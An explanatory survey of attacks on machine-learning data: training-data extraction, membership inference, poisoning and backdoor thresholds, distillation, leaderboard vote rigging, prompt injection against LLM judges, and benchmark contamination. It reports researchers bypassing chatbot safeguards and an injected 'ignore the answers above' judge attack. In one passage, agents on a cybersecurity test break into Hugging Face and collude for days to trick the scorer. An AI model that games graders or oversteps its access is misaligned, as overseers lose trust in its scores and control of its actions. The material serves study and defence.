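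A model's output may also match a training passage by coincidence, since some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. Asked for 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so predictability could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

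Even a memorized passage may be almost impossible to extract. The same researchers tested *The Da Vinci Code* on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a later novel by the same author for comparison. They found evidence that the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but an attacker allowed 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least probable memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract.

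### Planted secrets and private mail

Researchers can measure memorization most cleanly with a secret they planted themselves. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" to a model's training data. After training, they ranked the planted number against every other number that could have filled the gap, and calculated its exposure:

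$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

$|R|$ is the number of possible secrets. For a nine-digit number, $|R|$ is a billion, so a secret that the model ranks first has an exposure of about 30, while one ranked halfway down the list has an exposure of 1. Even when a secret has high exposure, an attacker still needs an efficient way to search the billion candidates to find it.

The researchers then trained a small model on the Enron emails, part of the mail used to test SpamBayes. The emails contained real credit card and social security numbers, and the researchers extracted three of these numbers in less than an hour.

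Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that an attacker could find secrets without knowing what to look for. They generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model. They selected 1,800 of the texts, searched the web for matches, and had OpenAI check those matches against the training data, which confirmed 604 memorized examples. Of these, 46 named people outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers and email addresses. About a third of the selected texts were therefore memorized, a rate that measures how well the search worked rather than how much GPT-2 had memorized.

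### Faces and pictures

Model inversion reconstructs what a class looks like to a classifier. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face-recognition models trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They started with a meaningless image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence that it showed a chosen person. Evasion attacks use the same gradient method but have to keep the image close to an original picture. The most skilled crowd workers could use the resulting image to pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

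Model inversion on a face recognition model recovers a face typical of a class, which identifies someone only because each class is one person. The same attack on a class of dogs would produce a blurred mixture of dogs, so a picture recovered this way is weaker evidence of memorization than an exact copy of a training picture.

Image generators can produce near-exact copies of pictures in their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized a picture. The researchers found 94 copies with an automatic comparison and a total of 109 when they also checked by eye, or about 0.03% of the pictures tested. These pictures were the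 most likely to be memorized, so the rate for the whole training set is probably far lower.

### Text from ChatGPT

A chatbot given half a paragraph tends to reply to it instead of continuing it, so the usual test is a poor measure of how much it has memorized. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal contact details.

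Because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, the researchers counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a large collection of web text they had assembled. The count is conservative because it excludes anything ChatGPT had memorized from other sources. The longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

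### Whole books from open models

Copyright lawsuits have since turned attention from scattered passages to whole books. Authors suing AI companies describe models as copying machines, while the companies say models store only statistical patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They took 100-token passages starting every 10 characters and counted the second half of a passage as extracted if the model, given the first half, would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

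Most models had memorized little of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The amount varied widely between books. The model could reproduce 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in pieces, each with a probability of at least 1% per attempt, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta. An older Llama model of similar size could reproduce 25% of *Harry Potter*.

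The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its own output back to it. With a little help at the chapter breaks, it reproduced all 304 pages of the book almost perfectly. This book was an exception, and the method requires control over how the model chooses its tokens. Tests on books published after the model's training found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so the other results are unlikely to be coincidence.

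### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial models have safeguards against copying, and their users control fewer settings. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from each book and asked it to continue. Two complied at once, and the other two refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers counted text as extracted only if it matched the book nearly exactly for at least 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

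| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch (words) | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These results come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they do not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than that chapter. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the book, even though the researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized. They told the developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems.

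Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can undo such safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on artificial stories had little effect, which suggests that the models were recalling text from earlier training. According to the paper, models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

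In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the two studies of books described above, argues that this percentage is invalid. It counts any match of five words or more, whereas the usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers also generated 100 versions of each excerpt and combined all the matches, which makes coincidental matches more likely. The summaries could also suggest the wording. If a summary mentions two cups and a kettle, a good writer might well produce "two cups on the table".

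Liu and colleagues' figures support much of this criticism. In the tests across authors, coverage averaged 48.5%, but more than three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book, were in matches of at least 50 words. Some individual results are much stronger. In GPT-4o's output, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

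Cooper also says that the paper lacks the control experiments needed to measure coincidental matches. The paper does report two controls with unrelated books, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% on the same measure. But neither the controls nor the GPT-4o result shows how often a fine-tuned model would match a book it had never seen when given a detailed summary of it. Repeating the test on novels published after the models were trained would show this.

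### Why repeated and unusual text is most exposed

Each time a passage appears in training, the model's parameters change to make that passage more probable. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes work that found larger models also memorize more. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

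Popular books are so exposed partly because websites quote them, which repeats their text in the training data. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete a few passages from one of the books Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested. These passages were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

Unusual text is at risk of being memorized for a different reason. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from its knowledge of English, but no general rule predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can lower its loss on them only by storing them. Rare backdoor triggers are similar, because ordinary text does little to dilute what the model learns about them. In the study of image generators, Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, although each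 occurred only once. The same approach found no copies in Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual pictures, so models do not always memorize unusual pictures.

### Membership inference and the problem of dates

Extracting a text from a model shows that it was in the training data, but a text that can't be extracted may have been there too. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether any given text was in the training data, usually from the model's loss on that text. An author could use it to find out whether a company had trained on their book, and a benchmark's developers could use it to find out whether their questions had leaked into the training data.

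Membership inference works poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that existing methods barely beat guessing in most of their tests. Developers train on so much text, often only once, that training on a single document changes the model's loss on it very little. Documents inside and outside the training set are also hard to tell apart, because a news article outside it may share many sentences with articles inside it.

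Some earlier studies had reported much better results. They typically used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles about events after the model's training as non-members. The two groups differ in their dates and subjects, so a method can separate them without detecting memorization. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr built simple classifiers that relied on clues such as dates, without using the model. On eight published tests, these classifiers did better than the best membership inference attacks.

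A fair test compares texts inside and outside the training set that come from the same source and period and were assigned at random. Outsiders can rarely arrange this for a commercial model. The Wikipedia experiment on OLMo 2 also separated its two groups by date, so newer subjects may account for some of the difference between them. Newer subjects are less likely to explain exact matches of 50 tokens than a small difference in loss. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the match between the two groups.

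### Poisoning to make a model leak

An attacker who can also write to the training set can make other people's data easier to detect, as Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues demonstrated in *Truth Serum* (2022). To find out whether a photograph of a dog is in the training set, for example, the attacker plants several copies of it labelled "frog". The model learns to label the picture "frog" with confidence if the original is absent, but its answer is noticeably different if the original is present, because the correct label counteracts the planted ones.

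On CIFAR-10, eight planted copies, about 0.03% of the training set, raised the share of members that the attack detected from 7% to 59%, while it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members. In a test on a language model, the attacker knew the words before a secret six-digit number and planted sentences with the same opening. This cut the typical number of guesses needed to find the number from about 9,000 to 230. Both attacks require the attacker to already know part of the data, so they are better suited to checking on a particular person than to searching for unknown secrets.

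### Deduplication and differential privacy

The simplest defence is to remove repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), found that this made models produce memorized text about ten times less often, without making them less accurate. Comparing all the documents with each other takes computation, and the process can miss slightly altered copies. Removing duplicates also doesn't protect a secret that occurs only once. When the researchers who had attacked Stable Diffusion removed duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained an image generator on the rest, they could still extract 986 pictures, down from 1,280.

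Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for every example, including those that occur once. A training method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of possible models $S$:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the limit on changes in an evasion attack.) If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data, then, ignoring $\delta$, no analysis of the model can raise that probability above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 88% when $\varepsilon$ is 2 and over 99.9% when it is 8, so a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees very little privacy.

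Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the total before each update. The noise hides the effect of any one example, but it also hides useful information, especially about rare subjects. Computing a separate gradient for each example also takes more memory and time. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start, had an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no sign of memorization in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

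The guarantee also covers only the unit of data the developer chooses, such as a single sequence. If the developer protects each sequence separately, a phone number that appears in 50 sequences is much less protected than one that appears in a single sequence.

A looser privacy setting may still help in practice. In *The Secret Sharer*, training with noise prevented extraction of the planted number even when $\varepsilon$ was too large to give a useful guarantee. That test used only one attack, though, and a better one might have succeeded.

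### Copying the model itself

Model extraction targets the model's parameters or abilities, which may have cost far more to produce than the data. An attacker can recover the parameters of a simple model quickly. The three-pixel classifier in the section on images computes the score $x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3$. An attacker who can see its scores can send it (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to read off the weights 1, −2 and 2, then send (0, 0, 0) to check for a constant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of calculation against commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

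Nobody can solve for all the parameters of a large language model this way, but a competitor can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a US congressional committee that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled'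 Claude* (2026).

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from industry partners. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check this evidence without the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, supports export restrictions on China.

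The reports by Semafor and The Tech Portal include no response from the three companies. In September 2025, before the claims about Claude were made, DeepSeek answered an accusation about OpenAI's models in material published with its *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used for pretraining may have contained AI-generated text.

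US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory dated 8 September 2026, and Anthropic has now named seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is a poor guide because it does not show how many answers a company used for training or how much they improved its model.

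## Benchmarks and leaderboards: attacks on the data used for testing

Tampering with test data falsifies a model's score but does not change the model itself, because developers are not supposed to train on that data. An attacker can still benefit from a false score, since developers advertise high scores and customers use them to choose a model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes another use, in which an attacker pushes a harmful model up a public ranking so that more people will download it.

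A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a method for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. A score can be wrong for four reasons.

| Problem | Who causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | A developer, without meaning to | A crawler collects test questions along with the rest of the web |
| Gaming | A developer, on purpose | A company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score |
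| Outside manipulation | Someone who need not own any of the models | A user votes again and again for a favourite |
| Exploitation | The model being tested | An agent tricks the software that marks its work |

The last of these became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Greenblatt and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the agents had spent days working together to try to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

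### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that anyone can vote on. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote.

Arena first turned votes into ratings with the Elo system, which is best known from chess. After a battle between models $a$ and $b$, the new rating of $a$ is:

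$$r_a' = r_a + \mu\,(\gamma - W), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_b - r_a)/400}}$$

Here $W$ is the expected result for $a$, given the old ratings. The actual result $\gamma$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $\mu$ scales the change in ratings. Suppose $a$ has a rating of 1,200, $b$ has 1,300 and $\mu$ is 4. The expected result for $a$ is 0.36. If $a$ wins, it gains 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 points and $b$ loses the same amount. If $b$ wins, it gains only 1.44 points and $a$ loses the same amount, because the result was less surprising.

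Arena later switched to the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes at once. The same formula turns raters' choices into a reward model's scores, but Arena gives each ranked model a single rating instead of scoring each answer.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Arena hides models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family or developer more than 90% of the time. However, Arena already discards votes when an answer mentions a name.

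A less obvious method is to send the same prompt to many models in advance, collect 50 answers from each, and train a simple classifier on the words in those answers. With the best prompts, the classifier distinguished a chosen model's answers from other models' answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. Prompts about mathematics and non-English prompts worked especially well. A classifier that used only the length of the answer was 63–78% accurate on English prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

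Half of the answers in these tests came from the chosen model. On a leaderboard with 129 models, a given model appears in about 1.5% of battles, so a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would produce more false alarms than correct identifications. Huang and colleagues assumed a 5% error rate when estimating how many votes an attacker would need.

They made the estimates by adding rigged votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones. In the table, "battles" includes those in which the attacker did not vote because the target did not seem to be present.

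| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper says that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 rigged votes, but in its own results for the top five models, the number ranges from 163 to 3,125. The model in third place was the hardest to move down, partly because it already had 77,509 votes. Genuine votes dilute rigged ones, much as legitimate emails diluted the planted one in the crude spam filter.

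### Rigging battles between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves almost every battle unused. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other battles too. The Bradley-Terry method fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third.

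Suppose a target model has faced only model B and won half of their battles, so the two have equal ratings. Model C has beaten B in 60 of 100 battles, so its rating is about 70 points higher than theirs. The attacker now adds 21 votes for B against C. This gives B 61 wins to C's 60 and moves its rating just above C's. The target's rating rises with B's, although the target took part in none of the rigged battles.

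In a simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, the simple attack raised six models by an average of 4 places, while rigging every battle raised them by about 10. According to the abstract, "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but the main tests used far more. The six models also started at an average rank of about 92 out of 129, so the results are weak evidence of how easily someone could change the top of the table.

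This attack requires the attacker to recognise every model. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time, on prompts that were not in its training data. Image leaderboards may have the same weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that pictures made by one model from the same prompt resemble each other and differ clearly from those made by other models.

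### Making rigged votes expensive

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack with $N$ actions as:

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the other terms are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only about $440 for the classifier. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, limiting votes per account raises the number of accounts the attacker needs, and CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each action.

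The site can also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker then needs a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, so 45,000 battles would cost roughly $99,000. However, Min and colleagues' classifier works on new prompts without retraining. A developer promoting its own model could also avoid the cost by adding a hidden watermark to the model's answers or by keeping a copy of every answer it gives.

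Another defence is to look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. This catches an attacker who votes at random when the target is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those battles. Adding noise to the published ratings exposes this second attacker but makes the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past results. Even with a strict threshold, their attack raised models by 6 or 7 places.

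Arena had bot protection, limits on voting and checks for malicious users before it worked with Huang and colleagues. It was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when the paper appeared in January 2025. Arena said then that it knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can gain an advantage on the same leaderboard without casting false votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

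Testing many versions inflates the score because every rating contains some luck. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured rating of version $k$, then:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

This is true even when all $N$ versions are identical. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

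Arena replied that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The two sides disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

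A rough calculation gives a result between these figures. The identical copies had error margins of around 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% margins. The best of 27 identical entries would then score about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ, the developer gains more, but part of that gain comes from choosing a model that voters actually prefer. Arena considers this a useful service to developers, though it is less useful to a customer whose needs differ from those of the voters.

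The two sides also disagree about access to data, which matters because developers can train on the prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning set from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show a gain in human votes.

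Arena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding their separate figure for models with downloadable parameters gives 38.6%.

Arena denied favouring large companies and said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this unconvincing because a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored best. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Under a policy from Arena (2026), a model's scores remain preliminary until its public release.

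Arena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that people could download.

### Fooling an automatic judge

Human votes take weeks to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer for each of 805 instructions and picks the better one. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this kind of judging with a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text for every instruction.

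Texts that praised their own accuracy and completeness won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a text that imitates the format in which the benchmark presents answers to GPT-4, the judge. It contains a command to ignore the answers above, a new instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. GPT-4 treats these as the real instruction and answers. Because the empty answers are equally good, it tends to pick the first, which the text labels as the null model's. The text also works when the benchmark presents the two real answers in the opposite order.

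This attack, a form of prompt injection aimed at the judge, won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's usual adjustment for answer length. Zheng and colleagues then added a string of odd characters at the start and changed it step by step, keeping the changes that made GPT-4 more likely to choose the null model. They used instructions from another dataset, so they did not need to see the test.

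| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model, before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Anyone who read these answers would see the trick at once. A cheating developer would more likely attach it to real answers, and Zheng and colleagues found that this also worked when they used GPT-3.5's answers and an open model, Llama 3, as the judge. Hiding the exact wording of the judge's instructions gave little protection. An attack prepared on reworded versions of the instructions still won 92.1% of comparisons when Llama 3 judged under the original wording. A filter for unusual text missed the version of the attack without the odd characters.

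Researchers kept using automatic judges afterwards, including Singh and colleagues in their ArenaHard experiment. OpenAI instead used trained human graders for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, although human grading costs more.

### A statistical test for leaked questions

Contamination is harder to prove than a rigged vote, because a good model can answer a question it has never seen. One test avoids this difficulty by looking at the order of the questions instead of the answers. It works when a benchmark's file lists its questions in an arbitrary order. Someone who suspects that a model trained on the file measures how probable the model considers the whole file, then shuffles the questions $m$ times and measures each shuffled version:

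$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : P(\text{shuffle}_j) \ge P(\text{published order})\}}{m + 1}$$

The numerator is one plus the number of shuffles to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the published order. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order should be equally likely to take any rank among the shuffles. If the model assigns it a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, $p$ is 1/100, a result that an uncontaminated model would produce only 1% of the time.

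The test compares the same questions in different orders, so it avoids the differences in date and subject that undermined many studies of membership inference. But it needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can rarely use it on a commercial model. It also misses questions that the model saw individually or in an order other than the benchmark's, and it does not measure how much contamination raised the score.

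### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers of coding models long relied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two separate faults in it.

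The first is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them in its prompts, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

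These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 problems were affected or how much the scores rose. The leak may not have come from the benchmark, because the original code and its release notes are public. A developer who trained on them would contaminate the model without using any test files.

The second fault is in the hidden tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution, such as one using a function name that isn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other flaws.

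The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that OpenAI examined. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the problems that OpenAI did not examine.

Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while contamination raises them. Contamination can also help a model pass a flawed test, because a model that has memorised the original solution can supply the function name the test requires. If the 82 flawed problems could be solved only from memory, a model that had not memorised the solutions could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench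 Verified*.

### Canary strings, private tests and fresh questions

The easiest protection against leaks is a canary string, a unique run of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, its developer probably didn't delete all of those documents. Canary strings only protect against accidental leaks, since a developer who wants to cheat can remove the string and keep the questions. They also fail when someone copies a question without the string, and one would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, whose problems were based on public code.

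Keeping the questions private is a stronger protection, because crawlers cannot collect unpublished questions. The makers still have to send the questions to each model they test, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could record them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could identify flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private organisations that hide part or all of their evaluation.

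Questions written after a model's training has ended cannot have been in its training data, though similar ones might have been. Outsiders can inspect them once the test is over. But somebody has to keep writing new ones, and if the new set is harder or easier than the last, scores from different months are not comparable. Arena gets new prompts from its users for free, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* presents this as an advantage over fixed benchmarks. The same policy lets developers request the conversations that involve their own models, so they can use those prompts to train later models.

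## What the ten cases show about where datasets are weak

The ten cases differ in who can add data, who checks it and whether anyone can undo the damage. The table also lists the smallest amount of planted data that worked in an experiment. Percentages are shares of the dataset, or of its tokens where marked.

| Data | Who can write to it | Who checks it | Smallest amount shown to work | Main attack | Can a bad copy be recalled? | Documented outside the laboratory? |
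|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and malware | Spammers, malware authors, users who report mail | Mail providers, antivirus engines | 101 emails (1%); 1,500 programs (0.25%) | Evasion, poisoning | Mostly, since operators can retrain | Yes: false reports to Gmail, doctored files on VirusTotal |
| Benchmark images | Almost nobody now | The compilers | 1 picture (0.06%), if only the last layer is retrained | Evasion | No | Only demonstrations by researchers |
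| Image link lists | Site owners, buyers of expired domains | Downloaders, if they check hashes | 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) through domains; 50 with Nightshade | Poisoning | The link, but not the downloads | No attack found through expired domains; artists use Nightshade |
| Wikipedia and Common Crawl | Anyone | Wikipedia's editors; often nobody elsewhere | Not tested: studies measured entry, not effect | Poisoning | The live page, but not the snapshot | Yes: Nepenthes text in FineWeb |
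| Pretraining corpora | Anyone whose text passes the filters | Automatic filters | 250 documents (0.00016% of tokens) | Backdoors | No | No confirmed case |
| Medical text and records | Anyone (text), staff (records) | Editors, doctors | 2,000 articles (0.001% of tokens) | Poisoning | A hospital's own records, but not public text | No confirmed poisoning; chatbots repeated bixonimania |
| Public source code | Anyone with a GitHub account | Vulnerability scanners | 160 files (0.2%) | Backdoors | The repository, but not the trained model | Possibly: a scam address in ChatGPT's code |
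| Post-training data | Raters, users, dataset publishers | Developers | About 34 examples (0.03%) | Backdoors | The dataset, but not the trained model | Users misled Tay; poisoning unconfirmed |
| Private and copyrighted material | Its authors; attackers need only queries | Developers who remove duplicates | 8 copies (0.03%), to detect one picture | Extraction | No | Researchers extracted text from ChatGPT |
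| Benchmarks and leaderboards | Voters, developers | Benchmark makers | 126 votes (0.007%), to gain one place | False scores | Votes, but not leaked questions | Yes: contamination of SWE-bench Verified |

The amounts cannot be used to rank the datasets by weakness, because the attacks achieved such different things. One picture changed a single answer, while 250 documents made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. As percentages of the datasets, the amounts vary by a factor of more than 6,000, but most of the counts lie between 30 and 2,000. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much work an attacker has to do. The counts may be similar partly because researchers chose to test amounts that one person could plausibly supply.

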